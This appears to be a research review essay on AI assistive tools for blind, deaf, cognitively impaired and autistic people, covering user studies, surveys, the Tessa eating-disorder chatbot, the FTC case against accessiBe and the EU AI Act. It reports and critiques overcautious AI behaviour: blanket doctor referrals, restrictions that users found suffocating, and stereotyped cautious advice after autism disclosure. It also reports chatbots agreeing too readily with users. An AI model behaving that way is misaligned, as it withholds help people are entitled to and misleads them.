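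Designers can make some of these checks easier. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that showing users where several AI descriptions of the same picture differ made them more sceptical. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reports a similar effect from ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore a picture by touch in layers instead of reading a single caption. More scepticism is useful only if users doubt the descriptions that are wrong, since a user who doubts everything gains little from the tool.

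Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) found in *More Than Just Access* that AI is beginning to replace requests to relatives, such as asking them to read a label. Errors that a relative would have caught may then go unnoticed.

### Visual aids that blind people built themselves

*Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) describes ProgramAT, a system that lets blind and low-vision people build their own tools. ProgramAT passes a user's request, made in ordinary language, to GitHub Copilot, an AI agent that writes the program. The user then runs the program on a phone, points the camera at something, and asks for changes. Over two months, five people made 37 tools and revised them 68 times.

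The tools each had a narrow purpose but used different kinds of models. ProgramAT could use YOLO object-detection models to find things, a text-recognition service to read text, and Google's general-purpose Gemini models to answer questions that needed more interpretation.

| Tool | What its maker would otherwise do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Car identifier for Uber rides | Call a sighted friend or a paid visual interpreter | Among one maker's most successful tools |
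| Mail sorter | Photograph each letter with Be My AI | Made sorting a pile of mail much easier |
| Hand-gesture interpreter | Call a paid visual interpreter, which he rarely would | Gave him information he had been going without |
| Kitchen-scale reader | Buy a talking scale | Worked, but was easy to replace |
| Straight-line walking guide | Nothing; she veered | ProgramAT could not store the starting view it needed |
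| Vacuuming helper | Feel the floor by hand | He found feeling the floor quicker |

General tools had several shortcomings for these users. Be My AI could describe a letter, but to sort a pile, a user had to photograph each letter and ask about it separately. A general app also lacks its user's own criteria for junk mail. Seeing AI's light detector used only tones, so one participant built a version with spoken descriptions, which a Braille display could show to someone who is both deaf and blind.

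The makers could not see whether a tool worked, so they tested it on items they already knew. The woman who built the mail sorter began with letters whose contents she knew, partly because she was worried about where the app sent pictures of her mail. This is a sensible first test but a weak one, because if a tool sorts ten known letters correctly, its maker can be 95% confident only that it missorts fewer than about 26% of similar letters.

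When a tool failed, some makers gave the same task to ChatGPT to find out whether the fault lay in the program or in the underlying model. One tool could detect whether a door's hinges were visible but could not reliably determine which way the door opened. Its maker blamed the model because he knew that AI systems often confuse left and right. Another tool invented a translation of some Braille. ChatGPT refused the same task, and the tool's maker took this as a sign that general models could not yet do it.

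Fixing one fault could introduce another. A participant who was happy with his car identifier's accuracy asked Copilot to make it faster. Copilot replaced Gemini with narrower, faster models, and the tool then announced cars quickly but often wrongly. A tool for locating food on a plate was meant to use every position on a clock face, but ProgramAT's general instructions allowed only the top half, because in navigation the bottom half is behind the user. The tool's documentation did not mention the conflict.

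The five participants, all comfortable with technology, also co-wrote the paper and judged for themselves whether their tools succeeded. The study is good evidence of what general tools lack, but weak evidence that most blind people could build safe replacements. One participant worried that less experienced users would get stuck with poor tools they couldn't improve.

Building physical aids seems harder still. In *Not Seeing the Whole Picture*, Kosa, Lee and colleagues (2026) had nine people with visual impairments use a GPT-4o assistant to help them assemble devices from sensors and buzzers, such as an alarm that vibrates when someone moves the user's bag. They made a variety of devices, but the assistant sometimes offered partial or invented solutions. It also gave too little help with checking a sensor's placement or finding out why it had failed.

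### Where users want a fixed function

The makers in Seehorn and colleagues' study preferred their own tools for specific tasks they repeated often, and general apps for everything else. Participants in the Maryland study wanted something similar when in a hurry. One suggested a button that would tell him only whether his clothes had a stain. A fixed function suits this kind of question because the user knows the question in advance and needs only a short answer.

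One participant in the ProgramAT study also wanted models trained for a single purpose. He praised OKO, an app for checking whether a pedestrian signal allows users to cross, and complained that tools based on language models always gave him at least one hallucination. But a narrower model can be less accurate, as the faster car identifier was, so a maker would have to compare it with a broader one on the same task.

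For other needs, no narrow tool may be available. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) notes that specialised tools for checking whether something is clean are rare, so blind people often use general voice assistants. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that general chatbots told blind people to "click the green button" even after they said they were blind. Be My AI, which is marketed to blind people, had a similar problem. It usually gave positions relative to the edges of the photograph, until one participant told it that she was blind and couldn't see the frame.

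The cook with the sausages and the woman looking for her umbrella both needed a tool that kept monitoring the scene and alerted them when something changed, which does not require a wide purpose. Instead, both systems waited for a question and answered it once. The cook's description tool left the cook to work out what to do next, which seems to support Hu and colleagues' case for broader assistants, but the woman had a general assistant and had to repeat herself far more often. ProgramAT can do a simple version of this monitoring by sending the same question to Gemini at regular intervals, so a user could ask for the umbrella once and move the camera until the tool finds it.

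As with the obstacle warner, the user could not tell what silence meant, and here it might also have meant that the program had stopped. A regular quiet tone would show that the program was still running, but not that it could recognise an umbrella. The user could check that by first pointing the camera at an umbrella whose position they already knew.

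## Surveys and interviews with disabled users

Each of the daily-use studies followed 20 people or fewer, nearly all of them blind or with low vision. Surveys can reach more than a thousand people with many kinds of disability, and interviewers can ask how it feels to live with a safety restriction. Both methods depend on what people noticed and remember, so they are better evidence of what users want than of how often their tools make mistakes.

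### The American Foundation for the Blind survey

For *The AI Quagmire* (2026), Silverman, Whistler and colleagues surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States between July and October 2025, including 1,070 who reported a disability or health condition. Disability organisations helped shape the questions, and people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. In August 2026, Hanuschock and Silverman published a closer analysis of the answers about image description, captions and AAC.

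Everyone in the sample already used AI at least occasionally, so the results leave out people who gave it up after a bad experience. The participants were also unusually well educated: 40% had a master's or doctoral degree. About 84% had jobs. Only nine people reported an intellectual disability and 31 a speech disability, compared with 368 who were blind or had low vision.

Silverman and colleagues asked about tools by function, such as turning pictures into text. People who used Be My AI, a general chatbot or a simple text reader would all have given the same answer, so the survey can't show whether narrow-purpose tools are safer than general assistants.

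### Errors that users reported

The researchers asked whether a tool had ever made a mistake that hurt the user or made their life harder. The question covers anything from a nuisance to a medical emergency.

| Tool | Group | Users | Reported a harmful error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image description | Blind or low vision | 290 | 61 | 21% |
| Image description | Sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 | 8% |
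| Image description | No disability | 164 | 15 | 9% |
| Captions | Deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | 13 | 24% |
| Captions | Hearing, with another disability | 473 | 57 | 12% |
| Captions | No disability | 315 | 14 | 4% |

The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts. Hanuschock and Silverman print 15% for hearing people with another disability, but 57 of 473 is 12%. They also print 9% for sighted disabled users of image description, but the count gives 8%. Among all sighted users, 29 of 332 (9%) reported a harmful error. The March report lists 91 disabled people as harmed by image descriptions instead of 75. The August analysis left out people whose later answers showed they did not use the tool, which may explain the difference.

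Blind and low-vision users may have had more chances to encounter an error, since 51% of them used image description every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. If every description had a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a harmful mistake, someone who used one description a day for a year would have a 17% chance of encountering at least one such mistake (1 − 0.9995³⁶⁵), while someone who used one a week would have a 3% chance (1 − 0.9995⁵²). A gap like the one in the table could therefore appear even if each use were equally risky for everyone. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two other reasons: blind users can't check the picture by eye, and some of them use the tools for medical and financial papers.

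The results for captions are harder to explain. Hearing people with other disabilities reported harmful errors almost three times as often as people without disabilities, although both groups can hear the speaker. Some may depend on captions because they have trouble processing speech or paying attention to it. Others may have voices that the software transcribes badly. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations. The figure for deaf and hard-of-hearing users is imprecise, because even in a random sample, 13 out of 54 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 37%.

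As in the diary studies, people could not report errors they never noticed, so a low number of reported errors does not show that a tool is safe. The participant whose app advised chewing tablets after reading a tube of ointment stopped using AI for package instructions and now plans to confirm them with a human. Another participant used AI to fill in tax forms that a screen reader could not read, and learned of serious errors only because a person checked the answers. Reports of harm could also rise while actual harm fell if users became better at catching mistakes.

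The survey also asked how accurate people thought the tools were. Disabled users of image description were more likely than nondisabled users to call it "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but disabled users of captions were less likely to say this than nondisabled users (50% against 59%). Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people detect errors in captions more easily than errors in image descriptions. This fits what is known about verifiability, but the groups are poorly suited to supporting the claim, because about nine in ten of the disabled caption users could hear and more than a third of the disabled image-description users could see. Disabled users may also rate image descriptions generously because the alternative is often no description.

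Most participants (64%) preferred human-written captions to AI captions, 22% considered the two equal, and 14% preferred the AI captions. Participants complained about accents, technical terms and background noise. One participant's captions showed a colleague using a racial slur she had not said, so a captioning error can harm the speaker as well as the reader. Another participant said AI captions were "horrible" at transcribing the synthetic speech of AAC devices. A deaf person talking to someone who uses such a device would depend on both tools, and testing each one separately could miss the problem.

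Some voice assistant errors took effect before the user could check them. One assistant misheard a dictated message and sent profanity to a professional contact, and others called former partners or the emergency services. A confirmation step, like the one suggested for brain–computer interfaces, would prevent many of these mistakes but would slow down everyone who dictates because typing is difficult.

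Only 27 participants used AAC. About half said their device's voice represented them well, but 22% said it did not represent them at all. Many of those who suggested improvements asked for a more human-sounding voice, and one wanted the device to use context to predict their words better. Another wanted an AI system to act as both a voice and an "intellectual advocate" that would translate complex ideas into accessible language. This would go well beyond completing a phrase. The more of the argument the system supplied, the harder it would be for a listener to tell which ideas were the speaker's own.

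### Privacy

Hanuschock and Silverman report whether image-description users would choose an AI tool or a human reader for help reading sensitive information in two hypothetical situations. About 60% would choose the AI if it neither saved nor shared the pictures, with no difference between disabled and nondisabled users. If the tool shared the pictures with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users would choose it.

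Many current tools work more like the second situation. Be My AI, for example, sends each photograph to OpenAI. A drop of 43 percentage points among disabled users suggests strong demand for models that run on the user's device, although a model small enough for a phone may read a blurred bank statement less accurately. Neither situation covers the common arrangement in which a company processes a picture and promptly deletes it, so the answers don't show whether people would trust a company's promise to do that.

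These are stated preferences, and people may act differently when they need a letter read and nobody is there to help. Participants in the VisionPal diary study photographed salary details and medical labels even though the app relied on GPT-4o. They may have cared less about privacy than the survey participants, or they may have had no better option, so makers can't take continued use as evidence that people are happy to give up their privacy.

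Human help can also reduce privacy, but 55% of the full sample thought using AI was less private than working with humans, while 16% thought it was more private. Silverman and colleagues also asked people to weigh privacy against the independence and efficiency that AI offers, and privacy mattered more to 36% of disabled participants and 43% of nondisabled participants. Disabled participants were slightly more willing to give up privacy for these benefits, perhaps because they gain more from them, though many were still unwilling.

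### Restrictions on AI for people with cognitive impairment

*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied people whom the American survey hardly reached. All 45 participants were aged 60 or over and had a diagnosed cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). The researchers interviewed 31 of them. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, a doctor or relative described how the person used AI.

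The participants used conversational systems for companionship, memory exercises, health questions and managing their health. Some of these systems relied heavily on large language models, while others combined a model with fixed rules. Most seem to have been, at least in part, restricted general models, but Meng and colleagues do not name the products. They also did not measure whether the systems helped people complete tasks, and trials of cognitive aids have not settled that question either.

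From the interviews, Meng and colleagues identified five "mechanisms" by which the systems protect or support their users.

| Mechanism | Example from the interviews | What some users disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the AI will say (capability constraint) | Asked about dizziness, the system listed possible causes and advised seeing a doctor | Too little information for everyday questions |
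| Involving another person (human oversight) | Changing the time of a reminder required a second person's face scan | Losing decisions they could make themselves |
| Keeping the user thinking (cognitive engagement) | Asked where some medicine was, the system asked whether the user had opened a certain drawer | Tiring questions |
| Limiting the relationship with the AI | The system ended a long chat and suggested doing something else | Interruptions to conversations they enjoyed |
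| Disclosing risks and offering controls | The system announced that it was recording | Warnings they did not understand |

Meng and colleagues see the questions that keep someone thinking as a form of enablement, because the person still works out the answer. The other mechanisms mainly protect people by limiting what the system does or what the user can do alone.

Capability constraint is the type most similar to the scope restrictions that researchers tested with refusal benchmarks. A constrained system may answer only on certain subjects, draw on verified sources, express less certainty, or decline requests that seem dangerous. Developers can set these limits with filters, assigned roles, or retrieval, in which the model looks up approved documents before it answers. The benchmarks measured how often a model refused, while in the interviews users described what it is like to be refused.

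Carers generally liked these limits. One doctor was pleased when a system flagged its uncertainty, because she feared that patients would absorb false information. Some patients agreed. The man who had asked about his dizziness trusted the system more because it did not present any cause as certain. But another man complained about being told to see a doctor even when he only wanted "a general idea".

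His complaint points to a safety problem as well as an annoyance. If a system recommends a doctor after every health question, the user can't tell from the recommendation which symptoms are urgent. Suppose five of 100 questions concern something serious. A system that recommends a doctor for all 100 makes 95 unnecessary referrals, and a user who learns to ignore them may also ignore the five that matter. A better system would answer ordinary questions about diet plainly and keep its firmest advice for dangerous symptoms. It would have to tell the two apart, which a system that refers every question doesn't have to do.

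The man who welcomed the cautious answer about dizziness strongly disliked having to consult his family about decisions he could make himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. He accepted a limit on what the AI could claim, which is the kind defenders of narrow tools usually have in mind, but objected to a limit on what he could do. A tool with a small, well-defined job can still take authority away from its user, as the reminder app did when it required a relative's face.

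Restrictions can also be worse in combination than alone. A woman with mild impairment said extra steps, compulsory family involvement, limited chats and limited information had turned tasks she could once do herself into a burden. The man whose reminder needed the face scan said this sort of care suffocated him. Meng and colleagues found such tensions among almost all the participants with mild impairment and many of those with moderate impairment.

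The study has weaknesses even as an account of people's opinions. Doctors selected the participants, and the paper rarely gives the number of people who made each complaint. The interviewers' prompts mentioned refusals and mandatory confirmations, which may have encouraged people to talk about them. Meng and colleagues say they built their categories from the transcripts and used the prompts only to organise the interviews. The complaints are specific enough to be credible, but their frequency is uncertain.

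### Why silence does not show consent

Complaints largely disappeared from the accounts of people with severe impairment. Makers can't tell from the study whether these people minded the restrictions or welcomed them, because carers supplied all of these accounts. Meng and colleagues also removed or qualified carers' claims about patients' inner states that went beyond what the carers could observe. The remaining material describes what people did, with almost no evidence of whether they objected.

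If d is the share of people who dislike a restriction and s is the share of those people who can say so, the share who complain is

d × s.

In a hypothetical example, 60% of people dislike a restriction at every stage of impairment. If 90% of them can express this when their impairment is mild, 54% of the whole group will complain. If only 5% of them can express it when their impairment is severe, 3% of the group will complain. Complaints could almost disappear without anyone becoming happier with the tool.

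Meng and colleagues offer several other explanations. People with severe impairment used the systems less often and for simpler purposes, such as checking a reminder, so they met fewer restrictions. Carers also often pressed the buttons and chose the options for them. One relative said, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." A patient's lack of frustration therefore did not necessarily mean that the product was easier to use.

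Some people may also have become content with less. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but was now right for him. His acceptance deserves weight because he could compare his past and present reactions and explain his view. A relative's remark that a woman with severe impairment does whatever she is told is much weaker evidence of acceptance, because she might follow a harmful instruction as readily as a helpful one.

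Makers' evaluations of their products can hide this problem. If they ask carers whether a system is safe and easy to manage, one that removes nearly every choice from the patient may score very well. Meng and colleagues suggest also recording whether users start interactions themselves, understand the answers, and ever reject or change a suggestion. If someone can't explain a preference, a researcher could offer them two versions of a tool on several occasions and see which one they return to. This evidence would be imperfect, but collecting it would at least let the person choose.

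Another possibility is to ask people about future restrictions while their impairment is mild, which is when Meng and colleagues recommend seeking users' views. But if the man who changed his mind had been held to his earlier preferences, he might now receive more information than he wants. Early preferences are a useful starting point if someone reviews them with the person as their condition changes.

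### Dignity of risk

Dignity of risk is the principle that disabled people should be free to take reasonable risks. According to Meng and colleagues, Tanis and Lewis applied it to AI in 2020, arguing that people with cognitive disabilities should keep opportunities to choose and not be given blanket protection from risk. The principle gives a reason to object to the compulsory face scan even if it prevented a few mistakes.

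The formula for the obstacle warner can make the disagreement more exact. Let Cf be the cost of making someone seek approval for a decision they would have made well, and Cm the cost of letting a harmful decision through. If approval always prevents the harm, requiring it is worthwhile when the probability of a harmful decision is above

Cf / (Cf + Cm).

A designer who assumes that unnecessary approval does the user no harm sets Cf to zero. This makes the threshold zero, so any decision with the slightest risk needs a relative's permission. Dignity of risk implies that Cf is greater than zero. If Cf is 1 and the harm from moving a reminder for a television programme is 4, approval makes sense only when a bad choice is at least 20% likely. If the harm from doubling a dose of medicine is 999, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The same person could reasonably move the reminder alone and need a second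 check before changing the dose.

Some supporters of the principle would reject this calculation. They could argue that an adult who understands a decision has the right to make it, even if the expected costs are slightly higher. The calculation matters more when the person's understanding is uncertain, but someone still has to decide whose estimate of Cf to use. A carer who has never needed permission to change an alarm may underestimate it.

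The principle does not excuse an inaccurate tool. Someone who asks for general information about dizziness can knowingly accept that it may not fit their case, but they can't knowingly accept the risk of a particular invented fact, because it looks like all the true ones. People can choose risks freely only if they are told honestly, in a form they can follow, how often a tool is wrong. One participant stopped what she was doing because of a warning she didn't fully understand, so her choice was not an informed one.

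Meng and colleagues propose systems that adjust their restrictions to the user. A system might relax its oversight when someone repeatedly makes sound decisions, or give more direct guidance when slow replies suggest fatigue. This would avoid treating everyone with a diagnosis alike. But the system would have to monitor the person's thinking continuously, and someone who answered slowly after a bad night might lose a choice without knowing why. It would also be harder to test than a system with fixed rules.

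They also suggest letting users see which decisions need oversight and mark the ones they consider their own. This seems a better starting point for people with mild impairment because it doesn't require guessing their mental state. No trial has tested either proposal yet.

### Autistic adults who choose general chatbots

Some autistic adults already ask general assistants for advice on communicating with other people, a job that a narrow tool might do. *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024) describes 11 autistic adults who asked a chatbot questions about their own workplaces and could compare its advice with that of a person working with the researchers. One typical question was how to make friends at work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues*.

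In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) report that participants preferred the chatbot and liked its structured answers, earnest tone and convenience. Practitioners who reviewed the advice thought some of it was misleading or potentially harmful, and that it often assumed a non-autistic point of view. Users' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the advice is good, especially when they ask because they find the situation hard to judge.

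Autistic workers have strong reasons to want private advice. *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (Curry, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 315 autistic adults in which close to a third had been dismissed from a job. Curry and colleagues interviewed 11 relatives and support professionals who help autistic workers and workers with intellectual disabilities. They found that workplace expectations often became explicit only after a worker had guessed wrong. Asking a colleague beforehand might prevent the mistake, but it also shows the colleague that the worker doesn't know the rule.

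*NeuroBridge* (2025) cites research in which autistic people preferred language models to human colleagues because the models were more available, neutral and private. By contrast, most people in the American survey thought AI was less private than humans, probably because the two groups had different risks in mind. A blind person using AI to read a bank statement may worry most that a technology company will keep a copy, while an autistic worker may be more concerned about what a manager hears.

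*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), an analysis of social media posts, found that autistic people often use ChatGPT to translate between autistic and non-autistic styles of communication, a theme that accounted for 36% of the material. They used it to soften blunt emails, look for sarcasm in messages, rehearse difficult conversations and speak for them when they could not talk. Some also gave it records of arguments and asked whether the other person was manipulating them. Posts can show the range of uses but not how common each is among autistic people, because those who post about ChatGPT may be unusually keen on it.

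The records of arguments show one of the main risks. Autistic users report that chatbots can confirm an interpretation instead of testing it, Curry and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. Suppose manipulation is present in 30% of the arguments that people submit, and a chatbot agrees that it is present in 90% of those cases but also in 60% of the others. When it agrees, the chance that the user is right is

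(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%.

The user started with a 30% chance of being right and may end up nearly certain, although the answer added very little evidence. The figures are invented, but the problem would arise with any adviser who agrees too readily. Users could partly test for this problem by submitting the same exchange as if they were the other person and seeing whether the chatbot changes sides.

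In the American survey, 8.8% of disabled participants had tried AI for psychotherapy or mental health support, some through specialised services and others through general chatbots. Four participants described safety problems, including responses that suggested dieting to someone with an eating disorder or supported delusions or suicidal thoughts. Others said they valued the constant availability and felt less judged. Four reports can't establish a rate of harm, but they show that AI's tendency to agree with users can be a serious risk for people in distress.

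Rewriting messages poses a different risk. Many autistic people "mask", meaning they hide their autistic traits to avoid stigma, and masking can harm their mental health. A chatbot that makes every email sound conventional may automate masking and remove the user's own voice. It could equally save the user the effort of rewriting by hand. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the person wants the change or feels they have no choice, and the posts aren't enough to determine that.

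### What changes when a user discloses autism

Some autistic people tell a chatbot about their diagnosis, hoping for more personal advice. Wohn and colleagues tested what happens when they do. The researchers wrote a dilemma for each of 12 stereotypes about autism, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance. In one, a tired worker asks whether to accept colleagues' invitation to drinks or go home. Six language models then generated variations, giving 120 versions of each dilemma.

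The researchers first checked that the dilemmas measured the right thing by comparing the models' advice to a user who claimed the stereotypical trait with their advice to a user who claimed its opposite. Then they compared advice to users who disclosed autism with advice to users who did not. If disclosure shifted the advice in the same direction as the trait, the model was treating the autistic user as though they fitted the stereotype. In all, the six models produced 345,000 responses.

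Four stereotypes affected most of the models. After disclosure, these models more often advised users to skip social events, avoid confrontations, stay with what they knew and not pursue romantic relationships. All six models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, now have successors, so the size of the effect may have changed. The method would work equally well on newer models.

Giving autistic users different advice may be appropriate. Going home may be the right choice for an autistic worker who finds noisy bars exhausting, and some of the 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed found the cautious advice affirming. Others called it infantilising and feared that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs. Their objection resembles that of the people with mild cognitive impairment, except that here no doctor or relative had asked for the protection.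 The users were also less likely to notice the protection, because a person who asks once can't compare the answer with the advice a non-autistic user would get.

### Whether a narrow tool could replace the chatbot

A narrow tool could avoid some of these problems. Its maker could test it on the same dilemmas with and without a stated diagnosis, and require it to offer more than one reading of an ambiguous message. *NeuroBridge* reviews one fairly narrow example, a language model built into a messaging app. Autistic users found it convenient for asking what a message meant and thinking about their own wording. They preferred it to tone indicators, which are short labels that mark a message as joking or serious.

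People's problems do not stay within one function. Someone may start by asking whether an email is sarcastic, then want help with a reply, and then ask whether to complain to a manager. Noora could not handle that conversation because it only lets users practise replies to prepared statements. A tool that could would need much of a general assistant's range, and its maker would lose much of a narrow tool's advantage in testing. A product sold to autistic people could also reveal a worker's diagnosis to anyone who saw it on their screen, while ChatGPT would not.

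*NeuroBridge* objects, as Noora's critics do, that most of these tools, narrow or general, require only autistic people to adapt. The system it describes instead uses a language model to help non-autistic people understand how autistic people communicate. But this depends on colleagues being willing to practise, and an autistic worker who has to answer a difficult email today can't wait for that.

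The supporters whom Curry and colleagues interviewed suggested more specific aids. One would discreetly alert a worker when their behaviour crossed an unstated boundary, another would turn vague feedback into clear steps, and a third would use bodily signals to prompt the worker to calm down. The workers themselves were not interviewed, so these ideas reflect what relatives and professionals think would help. Curry and colleagues warn that such tools could expose workers to surveillance by their employers. A wristband that detects stress has a much narrower purpose than ChatGPT, but a worker may have good reason to prefer the chatbot on their own phone if the wristband's readings go to a manager.

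## Incident reports, enforcement and regulation

A case report describes one failure in detail. It can prove that the failure is possible and often show how it happened, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the times the tool worked. Koenecke and colleagues, by contrast, could calculate how often Whisper invented text because they knew how many recordings they had run.

Public records probably miss most failures of assistive tools. Few of the harmful errors that people reported in the American survey would interest a journalist or a regulator. For example, if users noticed one harmful error in five and reported one in a hundred of those, only one in 500 would become public. A short list of recorded incidents would therefore be weak evidence that assistive AI is safe.

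Some records describe a danger before it hurts anyone. CISA, for example, warned of a security flaw in WHILL's powered wheelchairs. The warning doesn't show how likely an attack was, but the maker could fix the flaw before it caused an injury.

### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, promoted Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, to people looking for help. Its original version could only choose among replies its designers had written in advance. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, says in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that this version "couldn't go off the rails".

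In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people like her. It mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it said she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and advised her to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder, though many people could read this advice without harm. NEDA disabled Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

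In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Tessa kept its name and stated purpose, but it was no longer limited to a fixed list of answers. NEDA's chief executive says that Cass never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, says the change was part of NEDA's contract. Either way, the designers' tests of the scripted version did not cover the AI-generated replies.

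The generative feature may not explain every fault. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had urged her to eat fruit instead of "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws says this text came from the script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. If Rauws is right, Tessa gave advice that specialists considered harmful even when it was limited to scripted text.

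Makers can correct scripted faults more easily than generated ones. The snack advice disappeared soon after Ostroff complained. Rauws says Cass also dealt "right away" with a generated answer that broke NEDA's guidelines in early 2023, yet Maxwell received dieting advice later that spring. Anyone can read a complete script before release and delete a bad line, but a generative model can give the same bad advice in many different words, so correcting one answer may not prevent the next.

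Gizmodo reports Maxwell's point that nobody outside the organisations knows how many of 2,500 people received harmful replies from Tessa. The psychologist Alexis Conason got the same language about "healthy and sustainable" weight loss, so Maxwell's conversation was not a one-off. But both women were professionals checking the chatbot, and they may have asked questions that ordinary users didn't. The screenshots are compatible with a rate of 1%, which would mean 25 people received such advice, or 20%, which would mean 500. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, carries the same account as Gizmodo, so it adds no independent evidence about the rate.

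### The action against accessiBe

accessiBe sells accessWidget, a plug-in that changes how a website looks and behaves for a visitor without permanently altering the site's code. It is a narrow-purpose tool, but the person who buys it is usually not the person who needs it. A website owner pays for it, and disabled visitors find out whether it works.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international standard for making websites usable by disabled people. accessiBe claimed that adding one line of code to a site would immediately meet 30% of the requirements, through settings such as font size and colour contrast. It said its AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours by, for example, describing images and making menus work with screen readers, and would then rescan the site every 24 hours to fix any new problems. The standard plan cost $490 a year.

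The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, set out its case against these claims in the complaint *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*. Manual tests of websites that used accessWidget found errors such as these:

| What was on the page | What a disabled visitor met |
|---|---|
| Photographs of filet mignon and bison fillets | Descriptions such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" |
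| A five-star rating | A "previous" button |
| A 20% down payment in a mortgage calculator | The word "text" |
| A menu showing starters | A label saying that desserts were selected |
| A search box | No way to leave it with the keyboard |

accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked by hand.

The FTC could challenge accessiBe's claim that accessWidget would make any website compliant without knowing the product's error rate. A site complies only if every element meets every relevant requirement. If a tool handles each of a page's 200 elements correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole page will comply only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Even a fairly accurate tool would therefore leave most pages noncompliant, so the complaint doesn't show whether accessWidget made websites better or worse overall.

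A plausible wrong description such as "Brown bread" is harder for a blind visitor to notice than a missing one. The website's owner is unlikely to notice either, unless they use a screen reader.

The FTC also alleged that accessiBe paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including $1,900 for one of them, and sometimes asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored". Buyers who can't test the product have to rely on reviews, so this practice removed one of the few checks they had.

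accessiBe settled, which means that no court decided whether the allegations were true. The agency announced the case in January 2025, and Mondaq dates the final order to 21 April. Under the order, the Federal Trade Commission required the company to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. The payment equals about 2,040 annual subscriptions at the standard price. accessiBe's home page had claimed the trust of 167,743 businesses.

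The order regulates what accessiBe says about its product but doesn't require the product to work, so a blind visitor could meet the same errors even after the advertising becomes accurate. The order should still help indirectly, because a site owner who knows that a plug-in can't make a site fully accessible by itself has a reason to pay someone to check it.

### Intended purpose in European law

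The EU's AI Act also defines a system's intended purpose by how its maker describes it in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. Much of the Act depends on whether that use is "high-risk". Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, arrange for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which covers areas such as education, employment and biometrics, or because it affects the safety of a regulated product such as a medical device.

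The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The FTC took a similar position on accessiBe, which had mentioned in places such as its terms of service that accessWidget did not fix PDFs, audio or video. The Commission's draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

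The high-risk duties, originally due to start in August 2026, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on sale by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until their design changes significantly. Makers of restricted general models will need to know whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a product could remain exempt while behaving quite differently from the version that qualified.

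### The exemption for narrow tasks

Article 6(3) of the AI Act seems at first to write the case for narrow tools into law. It lets a maker declare that a system is not high-risk, although its use is on the list, if the system poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. As the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises them, the system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
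- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in decisions without replacing human judgment
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

Another law firm, Freshfields, gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

The exemption is much narrower than its wording suggests. It applies only to uses on the list, so an ordinary captioning app or photo describer doesn't need it, and it doesn't free medical devices from the rules for regulated products. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the four conditions narrowly, and systems that profile people can't qualify. Before release, the maker must write down its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping registration for these systems, but that proposal failed, according to Freshfields,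 and the 2026 amendment only simplified the form.

Whether the law treats an AI system as "narrow" can depend on how its output is used. Software that transcribes job interviews for a recruiter to read later seems to perform a narrow procedural task. But if the transcript goes to a second AI system that scores the candidates, the exemption for narrow tasks no longer applies, because the two systems together materially influence the hiring decision.

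But a transcription error can lose someone the job in either case. Speech recognisers make more errors for people with aphasia, and a recruiter who reads a garbled answer may judge the candidate as harshly as software would. The test in Article 6(3) is how directly a system shapes a decision. It doesn't cover how often the system fails for disabled people or whether they can check its output, which matter more to the candidate with aphasia. A maker could address this by recording error rates for disabled speakers in its written assessment, which the authorities can request.

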